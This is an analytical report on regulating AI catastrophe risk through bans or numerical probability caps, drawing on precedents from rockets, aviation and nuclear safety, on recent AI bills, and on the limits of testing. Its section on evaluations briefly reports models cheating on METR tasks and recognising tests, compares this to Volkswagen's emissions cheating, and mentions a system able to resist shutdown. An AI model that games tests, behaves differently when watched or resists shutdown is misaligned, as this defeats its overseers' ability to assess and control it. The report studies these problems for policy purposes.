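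A common reply to the objection is that people had fair notice: they knew the activity was illegal and could avoid punishment by not doing it. If someone does it anyway, the court convicts her of breaking the rule, not of endangering anyone. Duff and Marshall keep these two wrongs separate at sentencing as well, so a driver whose only proven offence is exceeding the alcohol limit shouldn't get a sentence that assumes she was also unfit to drive. An AI law could do the same, with one penalty for a forbidden training run and a heavier one if prosecutors prove that the run was dangerous.

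This reply works only if people can tell whether they are complying. Drivers may not know whether they are over the alcohol limit, so Duff and Marshall think the law must either give them a way to find out or be understood as a warning not to drink at all before driving. An AI developer can count the FLOP in a training run but may not know in advance whether the resulting system will exceed human abilities. A ban on building superintelligence would be fairer if it specified which kinds of work are clearly legal.

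Fair notice also can't justify a pointless law. A ban on bicycles would still be a bad law even if the government announced it clearly. Duff and Marshall's argument for obeying a harm-preventing rule applies only if the rule is well designed and doesn't burden people unreasonably.

The objection is weaker for AI in one respect. The driver who passed her tests knows that she is safe. A developer that can't tell whether its next system will be dangerous is more like the driver on the blind corner, who behaves recklessly even if the road turns out to be clear. Even if its training run is one of the 99 safe cases in the formula, the developer has still taken a risk with other people's lives.

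### Does AI development meet the conditions?

AI development plausibly meets the condition that dangerous cases look like safe ones. Two training runs can use the same chips and similar data but produce systems with different abilities, and a developer can't test a system that doesn't exist yet. Critics of a ban can reply that developers could test a model repeatedly during training and stop if it showed dangerous abilities. If those tests missed 2% of dangerous runs rather than 20%, the case for a ban would be weaker, because it would prevent one-tenth as many dangerous runs beyond those the tests caught.

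At present, developers also largely judge their own cases, and they have the incentives that Schuett and colleagues worry about. This condition is easier to change than the others because a law could give the decision to independent assessors. How much that would help depends on whether the assessors are better than developers at recognising danger.

Allowing a dangerous training run could cost far more than forbidding a safe one. Suppose a safe run is worth $10 billion to society. With the original figures, a ban would be better than screening if a catastrophe would cost more than about $4.5 trillion, which is less than 5% of what the world produces in a year. People who expect AI to remain controllable would dispute the assumption that 1% of runs are dangerous. If only one run in a million is dangerous, the catastrophe would have to cost about $45,000 trillion, or roughly four centuries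 of world output. Some people would say that extinction is worse than even that, but they would then be relying more on a judgement about the value of humanity's future than on evidence about AI.

The most disputed condition is that the lost conduct is worth little. An insider who must wait six months to sell shares loses very little, and a driver who has been drinking can take a taxi. But advanced AI might speed up medical research or make people much richer, so delaying it could lead to more deaths. If a safe run were worth $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, a ban would be better only if a catastrophe cost more than about $446 trillion.

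Supporters of a ban can reduce this loss by narrowing it. If the ban covered only superintelligence, people could still use less capable systems for much of the same research and would lose only the extra benefit of the forbidden systems. The Sanders–Casar definition also covers systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks. A ban that wide would give up more benefits, so justifying it would require either a larger possible catastrophe or stronger evidence that screening fails.

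## How do legal caps on risk work, and what would one for AI say?

Numerical limits on risk already apply to rockets, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. The limits differ in what they count and in what happens to a company that exceeds them.

### Caps already in force

An American company may launch a rocket only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than one in 10,000, according to *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. A casualty is a death or serious injury, and the expected number is the average over many imagined repeats of the launch. A one in 10,000 chance of injuring one person reaches the limit, and so does a one in a million chance of injuring 100 people.

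Under a separate limit, no member of the public may face more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty from the launch. Without this limit, an operator could meet the collective limit by putting nearly all the risk on a single farmhouse. For staff at neighbouring launch sites, the individual limit is ten times as high.

American regulations require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the limit at one in a billion per flight hour, according to Koessler and colleagues. The regulations also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a manufacturer can't let the aircraft's safety depend on one valve, even if it has calculated that the valve almost never breaks.

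The ban on single failures is useful because nobody can verify such a small probability by testing alone. By the same arithmetic as for road deaths, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, so they would have to run a single valve for about 340,000 years.

Dutch law limits the risk around plants that handle dangerous substances. At a home or a school, the chance that an accident would kill a hypothetical person who stood there all year without protection may not exceed one in a million per year. This assumption gives officials one figure for each location, so they can draw the limit on a map as a line around the plant and keep new houses outside it.

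The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has safety goals instead of caps. One goal is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living within a mile of it already face. If that risk is one in 2,000 a year, the reactor should add no more than one in two million. The NRC uses its goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new requirements. The goals are not licence conditions, so an operator doesn't break the law just because somebody estimates that its reactor exceeds a goal.

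| Activity | Limit | Unit | If the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launch (US) | One in 10,000 expected public casualties | Launch | The operator may not launch |
| Airliner systems (US) | About one in a billion for each catastrophic failure condition, and no single failure | Flight hour | The FAA does not certify the design |
| Hazardous plant near homes (Netherlands) | One in a million chance of death at a given place | Year | Officials refuse the plan, or the plant reduces the risk |
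| Nuclear reactor (US) | 0.1% of the existing risk of accidental death | Year | The NRC considers new requirements |

Some regulators set two limits on risk. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, companies whose risk falls between two such limits must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (*ALARP*), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and think it can discourage innovation.

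Regulators agree fairly well on the acceptable risk to one person, and many set it at one in a million per year. They agree much less on large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. A legislature could therefore find precedents for very different caps on AI risk.

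### The calculation behind a launch

To get a licence for a rocket flight that heads out over the sea and later briefly crosses an inhabited island, a company has to show how it estimated the risk.

The company first simulates the normal flight, including the effects of wind and small differences in how the rocket performs. It then simulates malfunctions, such as an engine failure or a software fault, and works out how the rocket would break up and where the pieces would land. Next, it has to work out who would be underneath, allowing for the time of day and for the buildings people are in, because a roof may stop a small fragment but not a large one.

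This gives the expected number of casualties if the rocket fails at a particular point. The company multiplies that number by the chance of a failure there and adds up the results for the whole flight:

**expected casualties = sum of (chance of each failure × expected casualties if it happens)**

With some made-up figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Part of the flight | Chance of failure | Expected casualties if it fails there | Contribution to the total |
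|---|---|---|---|
| Near the coast | 2% | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Over the sea | 3% | 0.0001 | 0.000003 |
| Over the island | 0.2% | 0.03 | 0.00006 |
| Whole flight | 5.2% | | 0.000073 |

The limit is 0.0001, so the launch passes. The island contributes more than four-fifths of the total even though the rocket is least likely to fail there. If the chance of failure over the island were 0.4% instead of 0.2%, the total would be 0.000133 and the launch would be unlawful.

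The rules also contain a test that ignores how unlikely a failure is. For each failure it can reasonably foresee, the operator calculates the expected casualties assuming the failure happens. If the result is above 0.001, the operator must have a way to abort the flight, or satisfy the FAA that the rocket has already proved reliable enough. If it is above 0.01, the abort system must also meet a stricter standard. Over the island the result is 0.03, 30 times the first threshold, so a company can't launch just by arguing that a disaster there is very improbable.

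### What makes a cap enforceable?

The launch cap works partly because rockets have a record of failing. If a vehicle has flown at least twice, its operator must take account of how every flight went, including mishaps and anomalies. For a vehicle with fewer flights, the operator must use the results of other vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. After each flight, the operator compares the data with its assumptions and must resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again, so a bad estimate can come to light without anyone getting hurt.

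It also helps that engineers can split the system into parts and estimate its risk from their failure rates, but the estimate depends on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose an aircraft can fly with either of two control systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both happening in the same hour is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the aviation limit. If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both systems, such as a fire, the chance of losing both is about one in 10 million per hour, which is 100 times the limit.

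This method has never suited software well. Engineers can measure how quickly a valve wears out, but a programming error is either present or absent, and if present, it is in every copy. Aviation regulators generally require a more rigorous development process for software whose errors would be more serious, rather than an estimate of the probability of an error. This is an awkward precedent for a probability cap on AI, since the regulators best known for using such caps make an exception for ordinary software.

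A cap is also easier to enforce when the regulator specifies how to calculate the risk. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) sets out an acceptable method for the test that assumes a failure, and an operator may propose another if it is equally safe. Dutch authorities go further and prescribe the software for calculating risks around hazardous plants. A company then has less room to choose the model that gives the most convenient answer, although every company may make the same mistake if the official model is wrong.

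Finally, the regulator needs staff who understand the submission. A launch applicant must disclose and justify its assumptions, and show that its method gives results at least as cautious as the evidence from earlier mishaps and tests. These requirements would achieve little if nobody at the FAA could spot a bad assumption about debris.

Even the launch cap covers only falling debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects, which engineers know how to model. The FAA decides case by case about any other hazard a launch poses to the public. Many of the worst AI scenarios would probably belong in this second group.

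### How would a risk threshold work for AI?

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on *estimated* risk. Under a probability cap, whether a developer breaks the law therefore depends on the official estimate, even if that estimate turns out to be badly wrong.

The threshold can be used directly in decisions, as it is for rockets. A developer estimates the risk of releasing a model and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.

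A cap on risk can also work indirectly, by helping to decide which abilities in a model should trigger which safeguards. Suppose a government will accept an increase of at most one in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Its analysts believe that ten groups each attempt one attack a year, and that each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success. They think a model that could troubleshoot laboratory work would raise that chance to three in 100,000. The yearly chance of a successful attack would then rise by about one in 5,000, which is twice the limit. So the government makes that ability a capability threshold and requires safeguards that remove at least half of the extra risk.

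From then on, the developer has to test only whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work and whether its safeguards are good enough. But the original estimate may be wrong. If 100 groups are making attempts, the same safeguards would allow ten times as much risk as the government intended. The developer may be unable to notice this, because governments hold most of the intelligence about such groups, while companies know more about the models.

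Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds while risk estimates are so uncertain, but they still see several uses for a risk threshold. It lets a regulator compare different kinds of danger, whereas separate capability thresholds might unintentionally allow far more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens. It also stops a company from deciding how much risk is acceptable after seeing the risk estimate.

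Koessler and colleagues accept that a threshold gives the company an incentive to adjust the estimate instead. They suggest, among other things, dividing the work. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much the model helps with each stage: forming the idea, obtaining the material, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. No single assessor would then control the final number. This would make deliberate manipulation harder, but it wouldn't help if all the assessors had overlooked the same route to an attack.

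Another objection is that people can use AI, like electricity, for almost anything, so its maker can't foresee every consequence and shouldn't have to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues think this is a reason to limit what the threshold covers. For instance, it might apply only to large-scale harm from a single event, and only where no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible.

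### What did experts think of a strict limit?

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about these choices in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's expert network. In September and October 2024, 166 of them took part and rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
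| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
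| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The strict decision rule is close to a probability cap, and its average rating was exactly zero. The participants wanted developers to estimate risk and pay attention to the result, but they did not agree that a high estimate should automatically stop a system. They were more favourable to *red lines*, meaning abilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards a company adds. They gave an average rating of 1.27 to the statement that a company should pause development and deployment after crossing one. Such a pause rule is nearer to a conduct ban, though it depends on a test of the system's abilities.

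These results are weaker evidence against a cap than they might seem. An average of zero can mean that most participants had no opinion or that they disagreed with one another. Participants were also judging the methods of 2024, and someone who opposed a strict rule because estimates were unreliable might support one if the estimates improved. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea.

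The survey isn't an independent check on Koessler and colleagues either. Schuett co-wrote both papers, and the survey team took advice on the survey's statements from people who had drafted policy papers on thresholds. The organisers also ran an open consultation with 45 participants, some of whom were blunter about the practical problem. One wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

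### AI laws without a number

No binding AI law appears to set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Several laws and bills mention risk or probability, but they leave it to a company, an auditor, an agency or a court to decide what level is acceptable.

The European Union's AI Act calls for measures against systemic risk that are proportionate to the risk and take its severity and probability into account, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability. The details are in a 2025 Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory chooses and justifies its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk. Normally it defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and it may add estimates of probability. It also includes a safety margin and commits to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. A company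 could therefore adopt a probability cap under the Code or use capability thresholds alone.

American states mostly describe the risks they regulate with words such as "material" and "unreasonable". California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose those thresholds. New York's legislature passed a version of its RAISE Act in 2025 that barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor signed the bill after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law. Illinois was the first state to pass a law requiring annual independent audits of frontier models,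 according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

The most detailed federal attempt to define acceptable risk was a June 2026 draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors would consider the probability and size of both. The draft sets no maximum probability, so it would allow a more useful model to be more dangerous.

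The difference from a cap can be large. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. An extra safeguard would remove the danger completely. Whether the developer may release the model without the safeguard depends on the test:

| Test | If the safeguard costs $200 million | If the safeguard costs $2 billion |
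|---|---|---|
| Probability cap of one in 10,000 | No | No |
| Duty to avoid unreasonable risk | Probably not, because the safeguard costs less than the expected loss | Probably yes |
| Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |

This is a simple reading of the last two tests. A court might call a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster unreasonable whatever the safeguard costs, and an assessor might give extra weight to the worst outcomes. But the draft's definition would not require the assessor to do so, and a developer that expected its model to cure diseases could claim benefits worth trillions.

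Under the draft, the assessors would be private *independent verification organisations* licensed by a federal centre. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire one and give it access to staff, records and systems. The organisation would check at least twice a year whether the developer's safeguards reached the acceptable level. It could lose its licence if models it had verified proved to be inadequately protected. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, however, it would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model it had audited. Because it would depend on developers for its fees and couldn't be sued after a disaster, it would have less reason to be strict than the licensing rules alone suggest.

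Regulators could still have added a numerical limit on risk later. The draft would let the Secretary of Commerce write regulations on the thresholds and methods that developers use to assess catastrophic risk. That power would expire after three years, which is not much time to develop a method, agree on a limit and train people to enforce it.

Congress never took up the draft as a single bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft's sponsors split it up because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the pieces could be recombined in time for a vote in December. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times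 opinion column, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but said Congress was unlikely to pass it without weakening it.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the new bill, describes the bill's standard as "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Fathom likes that the bill doesn't fix one testing method in law, since competing verifiers could improve their methods as the science develops. The Dutch approach, by contrast, requires everyone to use the same model. The bill's approach allows faster progress, but two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same system, and developers would have a reason to hire the more lenient one. Fathom also wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

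### What would a probability cap for AI have to specify?

A legislature that wanted a real cap might start with a sentence like this:

> A developer may not start a training run or release a model if doing so has more than a one in 100,000 chance, as estimated by the agency's method, of causing more than 1,000 deaths within ten years.

Almost every phrase needs a decision that could change the result.

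The cap applies to each decision separately. If five companies each make 40 such decisions a year, and every one carries exactly the permitted risk, the chance of a disaster is about one in 500 per year and nearly 10% over 50 years. A yearly cap for the whole industry would prevent this, but the agency would then have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies. Koessler and colleagues describe the same issue in spaceflight. American regulators once had separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, each 30 in a million, and later replaced them with a single limit about equal to their sum. An AI law with a separate cap for each danger would likewise allow more risk overall each time the legislature added a danger to the list.

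The word "cause" is hard to apply when several companies are building similar systems. A developer could argue that its model adds nothing to the danger because a rival is about to release one just as capable. If the rival makes the same argument, both models will be counted as below the cap. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The law could avoid this by comparing every model with a world with no model that capable, but this would sometimes blame a company for harm that would have happened anyway.

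The ten-year period is also a choice. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month period would fit the business cycle but leave out an attack that took terrorists several years to prepare. A longer period covers more of the danger but is harder to assess.

The 1,000-death threshold applies equally to a serious accident and human extinction. A limit on expected casualties, like the one for rockets, would distinguish between them. But with eight billion people at risk, keeping expected deaths below one in 10,000 would mean keeping the chance of extinction below one in 80 trillion for each decision. No plausible evidence could show that a developer had met such a limit, so in practice it would ban anything with a conceivable route to extinction.

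A legislature could instead set the cap by weighing costs against benefits. Shipping regulators have done this by measuring benefits as company revenue and aiming for the same ratio of benefits to deaths as in aviation. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work for AI, because it leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery. It would also leave out the value of humanity's survival.

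The law must also deal with uncertainty about the risk estimate. Suppose the agency's experts think there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in 1,000. The most likely figure is well below the cap of one in 100,000, but the average, weighted by how likely each figure is, comes to about one in 10,000, or ten times the cap. The model would therefore be lawful if "probability" meant the most likely figure and unlawful if it meant the average. Somebody also has to produce the evidence. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, would require developers to do so before they could get a licence.

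Some of the most useful parts of the existing rules could apply to AI even without a reliable estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Following the launch rules, a law could require a tested way of shutting down any system whose failure would do enough harm. A system able to resist being shut down would not meet this requirement, even if its developer put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Following the aviation rules, the law could also forbid any design in which the failure of one safeguard would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards were independent, which may be hard if one AI system is monitoring another that had similar training.

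## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to enforce a cap?

To enforce a cap of one in 100,000 on each training run or release, an agency has to decide whether the risk from a particular run or release is above or below that number. It needs evidence good enough to distinguish one in a million from one in 1,000, but it doesn't need an exact probability. The most direct way to get such evidence is to try something many times and count the failures.

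### How much can testing show?

If something never fails in *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate that fits the result, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and it is the same arithmetic as for the 30 million road trips. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling the results of medical studies, recommends the rule when a study has detected no cases of a suspected side effect.

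| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| One in 100 | 300 |
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| One in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million |

A single failure raises the last figure to about 4.7 million. The guide also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for side effects, since three million trials prove little if the harm takes ten years to appear.

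AI developers can run millions of trials for small failures. A company could send a chatbot three million requests for help with a nerve agent and check every answer. If none is dangerous, the failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below one in a million. But attackers keep rewording their requests until something works, so the requests that matter most are not a random sample.

Regulators cannot estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by releasing a model 300,000 times and counting the catastrophes, because a catastrophe is the event that the law is meant to prevent.

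### What did engineers learn from aircraft software?

Engineers faced a milder version of this problem with software for flying aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

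Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

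Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, she should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To expect a million hours after such a short test, she would need to have expected roughly that many before the test began.

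They applied the same reasoning to track records. If a method of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n+1)/(n+2). By this formula, an AI developer with 20 releases and no catastrophe would have a 1/22 chance, or about 4.5%, of a catastrophe on the next release. Twenty safe releases therefore prove little by themselves, even on the generous assumption that the next model resembles the earlier ones. The 4.5% figure isn't a sensible estimate of AI risk, because people know other things about these systems.

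Very reliable software exists. Bell's American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew the switches were this reliable from operating many copies of them. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify confidence in that level of reliability before software is put into use, even by combining failure-free tests with a good development process and backup systems.

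*"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) found the original paper's message still valid, although cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests affordable. Part of the doubt was now whether engineers could trust the simulation and the program that checked the test results. The 2011 paper also denied that the original had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it.

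### Can a model see through the test?

AI evaluations now have trouble with both the simulation and the scoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. These figures differ by a factor of about 25, even though METR was measuring ability, which is easier to measure than risk.

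Models can also often tell that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given a random example of each, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 92% on the same measure.

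A test predicts later behaviour only if the test conditions resemble the later ones in the ways that affect behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. If an AI model recognised nine tests in ten and always behaved well in those, a million trials without a failure would contain only 100,000 informative ones, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be ten times higher than it appeared. If the model recognised every test, the trials would provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

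### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Without trials, an estimate of catastrophic risk has to come from an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report giving a one in a billion chance of catastrophe really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. The total probability of a catastrophe X also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

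**P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)**

In one example, an argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000.

| Case | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 999 in 1,000 | One in a billion | About one in a billion |
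| The argument is flawed | One in 1,000 | One in 1,000 | One in a million |

The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second row, so lowering the report's figure further would barely change the total.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives were at stake.

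They applied their method to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is far larger than that.

Ord and colleagues propose judging whether an argument is sound by examining its background theory, its model of the particular situation and its calculations separately. For an AI safety case, an assessor might be 90% sure that the theory of how the system works is adequate, 80% sure of the model built on it, and 99% sure of the arithmetic. The argument then has about a 71% chance of being sound. If the argument's estimate of the risk is one in a million, but the risk would be one in 1,000 if the argument were flawed, the overall risk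 is about one in 3,500, or about 29 times a cap of one in 100,000.

Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake is generally as likely to make an estimate too high as too low, but they argue that almost any correction will raise an estimate that is already close to zero. No argument can be certain, but they say a second, independent argument can help an activity pass, because both would have to fail. The collider had a second argument because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Advanced AI has no similar natural record.

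The weakest part of the method is the estimated chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. This estimate has to be a rough guess that nobody can check, and enforcing a very low cap would depend heavily on it. If an assessor guesses one in 1,000, a developer can meet a cap of one in 100,000 only if its argument is at least 99% likely to be sound. If the assessor guesses one in ten, the argument must be at least 99.99% likely to be sound.

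### How far apart are the expert estimates?

Correcting for flawed arguments barely changes an estimate of 10%. Many AI researchers give figures around that size, but the problem with their estimates is how much they differ.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. One group estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, and some very high answers raised the average to 16%. A second group estimated the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, although this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The difference in wording, or chance differences between the groups, doubled the median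 estimate.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) collected forecasts from 169 people, who argued about them in teams and revised them between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

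Enforcing a cap requires a probability for each decision, and deriving one from these forecasts requires a further guess about how the risk is distributed. The simplest guess is that it is spread evenly over the 78 years and over all the industry's major decisions.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Chance per year | One in 3,600 | One in 610 |
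| Chance per decision, with 200 decisions a year | One in 720,000 | One in 120,000 |
| Chance per decision, with 10 decisions a year | One in 36,000 | One in 6,100 |

Both groups' forecasts imply that an average decision is under the cap of one in 100,000 if there are 200 equally risky decisions a year, but over it if there are ten. Going from 200 decisions to ten raises the estimated risk per decision by a factor of 20, while the disagreement between the groups changes it by a factor of about six. The calculation also leaves out smaller disasters that the cap would cover, and it doesn't show whether a particular model is more dangerous than average.

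Neither survey is recent, and good forecasters can be wrong about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in the summer of 2025. One surprise doesn't discredit the other forecasts, but it is a reason for regulators not to treat the lower estimates of catastrophe as safe upper bounds.

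### Can narrower risks be modelled?

Analysts can model a specific kind of harm instead of estimating one number for all AI catastrophes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does this for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm from a success. It makes this calculation with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. A further multiplier depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

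Anterola and colleagues start their calculation from an estimate that cybercrime would cause $500 billion of harm a year without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a new model raised both the number of attempts and their success rate by 1%, it would add about $10 billion a year on the central estimate, and between $2 billion and $20 billion across the range. A legal limit of $5 billion would fall inside that range, even though the example assumes that everyone agrees on the model's exact effect.

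Losses reported to the FBI were $16.6 billion in 2024. A regulator who started from that figure would get an estimate about one-thirtieth of the central one. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound because many losses go unreported.

Small errors in measuring an AI agent's skill can also cause large errors in the estimated chance that an attack succeeds. An attack often requires a series of steps, so analysts multiply the chances of completing each one. Researchers have tested AI agents on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each step it reached would finish the attack 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish 19% of the time. An error of five percentage points in the estimate for each step could therefore change the estimated chance of success by a factor of almost six.

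Anterola and colleagues say they chose the success probabilities, attack volumes and release multipliers themselves, for illustration. They want later versions to use structured expert estimates, incident records and audits of safeguards, and they don't intend the current model to be used to decide whether a company may release a system.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which link the causes of an attack in a diagram and give each one a probability that depends on the others. Analysts can update the result when they get new evidence, and those who disagree can at least see which number they disagree about. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a model can break into a well-defended network. They run a test that a capable model would pass 90% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability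 that it is capable rises to 50%.

Anterola and colleagues used the same structure for biological weapons as for cyberattacks, but found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. They didn't estimate harm from AI that automates AI research, because the danger doesn't follow one particular path. Instead, they propose watching for a model that speeds up AI progress beyond its previous trend. Such a speedup could be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't give the probability of losing control of the system.

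### What does "low" risk mean?

Developers mostly describe risk in words. In the system cards they published with new models in 2026, they used ratings such as "low" without saying what probability that meant. Such words can hide large disagreements. In the 1950s, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had written together. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. "Low" could cover an even wider range in relative terms, since one reader might take it to mean 1 in 50 and another 1 in a million.

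The thresholds behind these ratings are often just as vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" for someone making a biological weapon. Two regulators could apply that phrase differently to the same test results.

Companies' thresholds also measure different things. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm, and OpenAI's to what a model can do. The same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold at all. A regulator therefore can't turn the companies' ratings into probabilities just by asking each company to define its terms.

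Outside reviewers have not settled this question either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which scientists from many countries wrote for policymakers, lists how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging risks among the evidence gaps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change.

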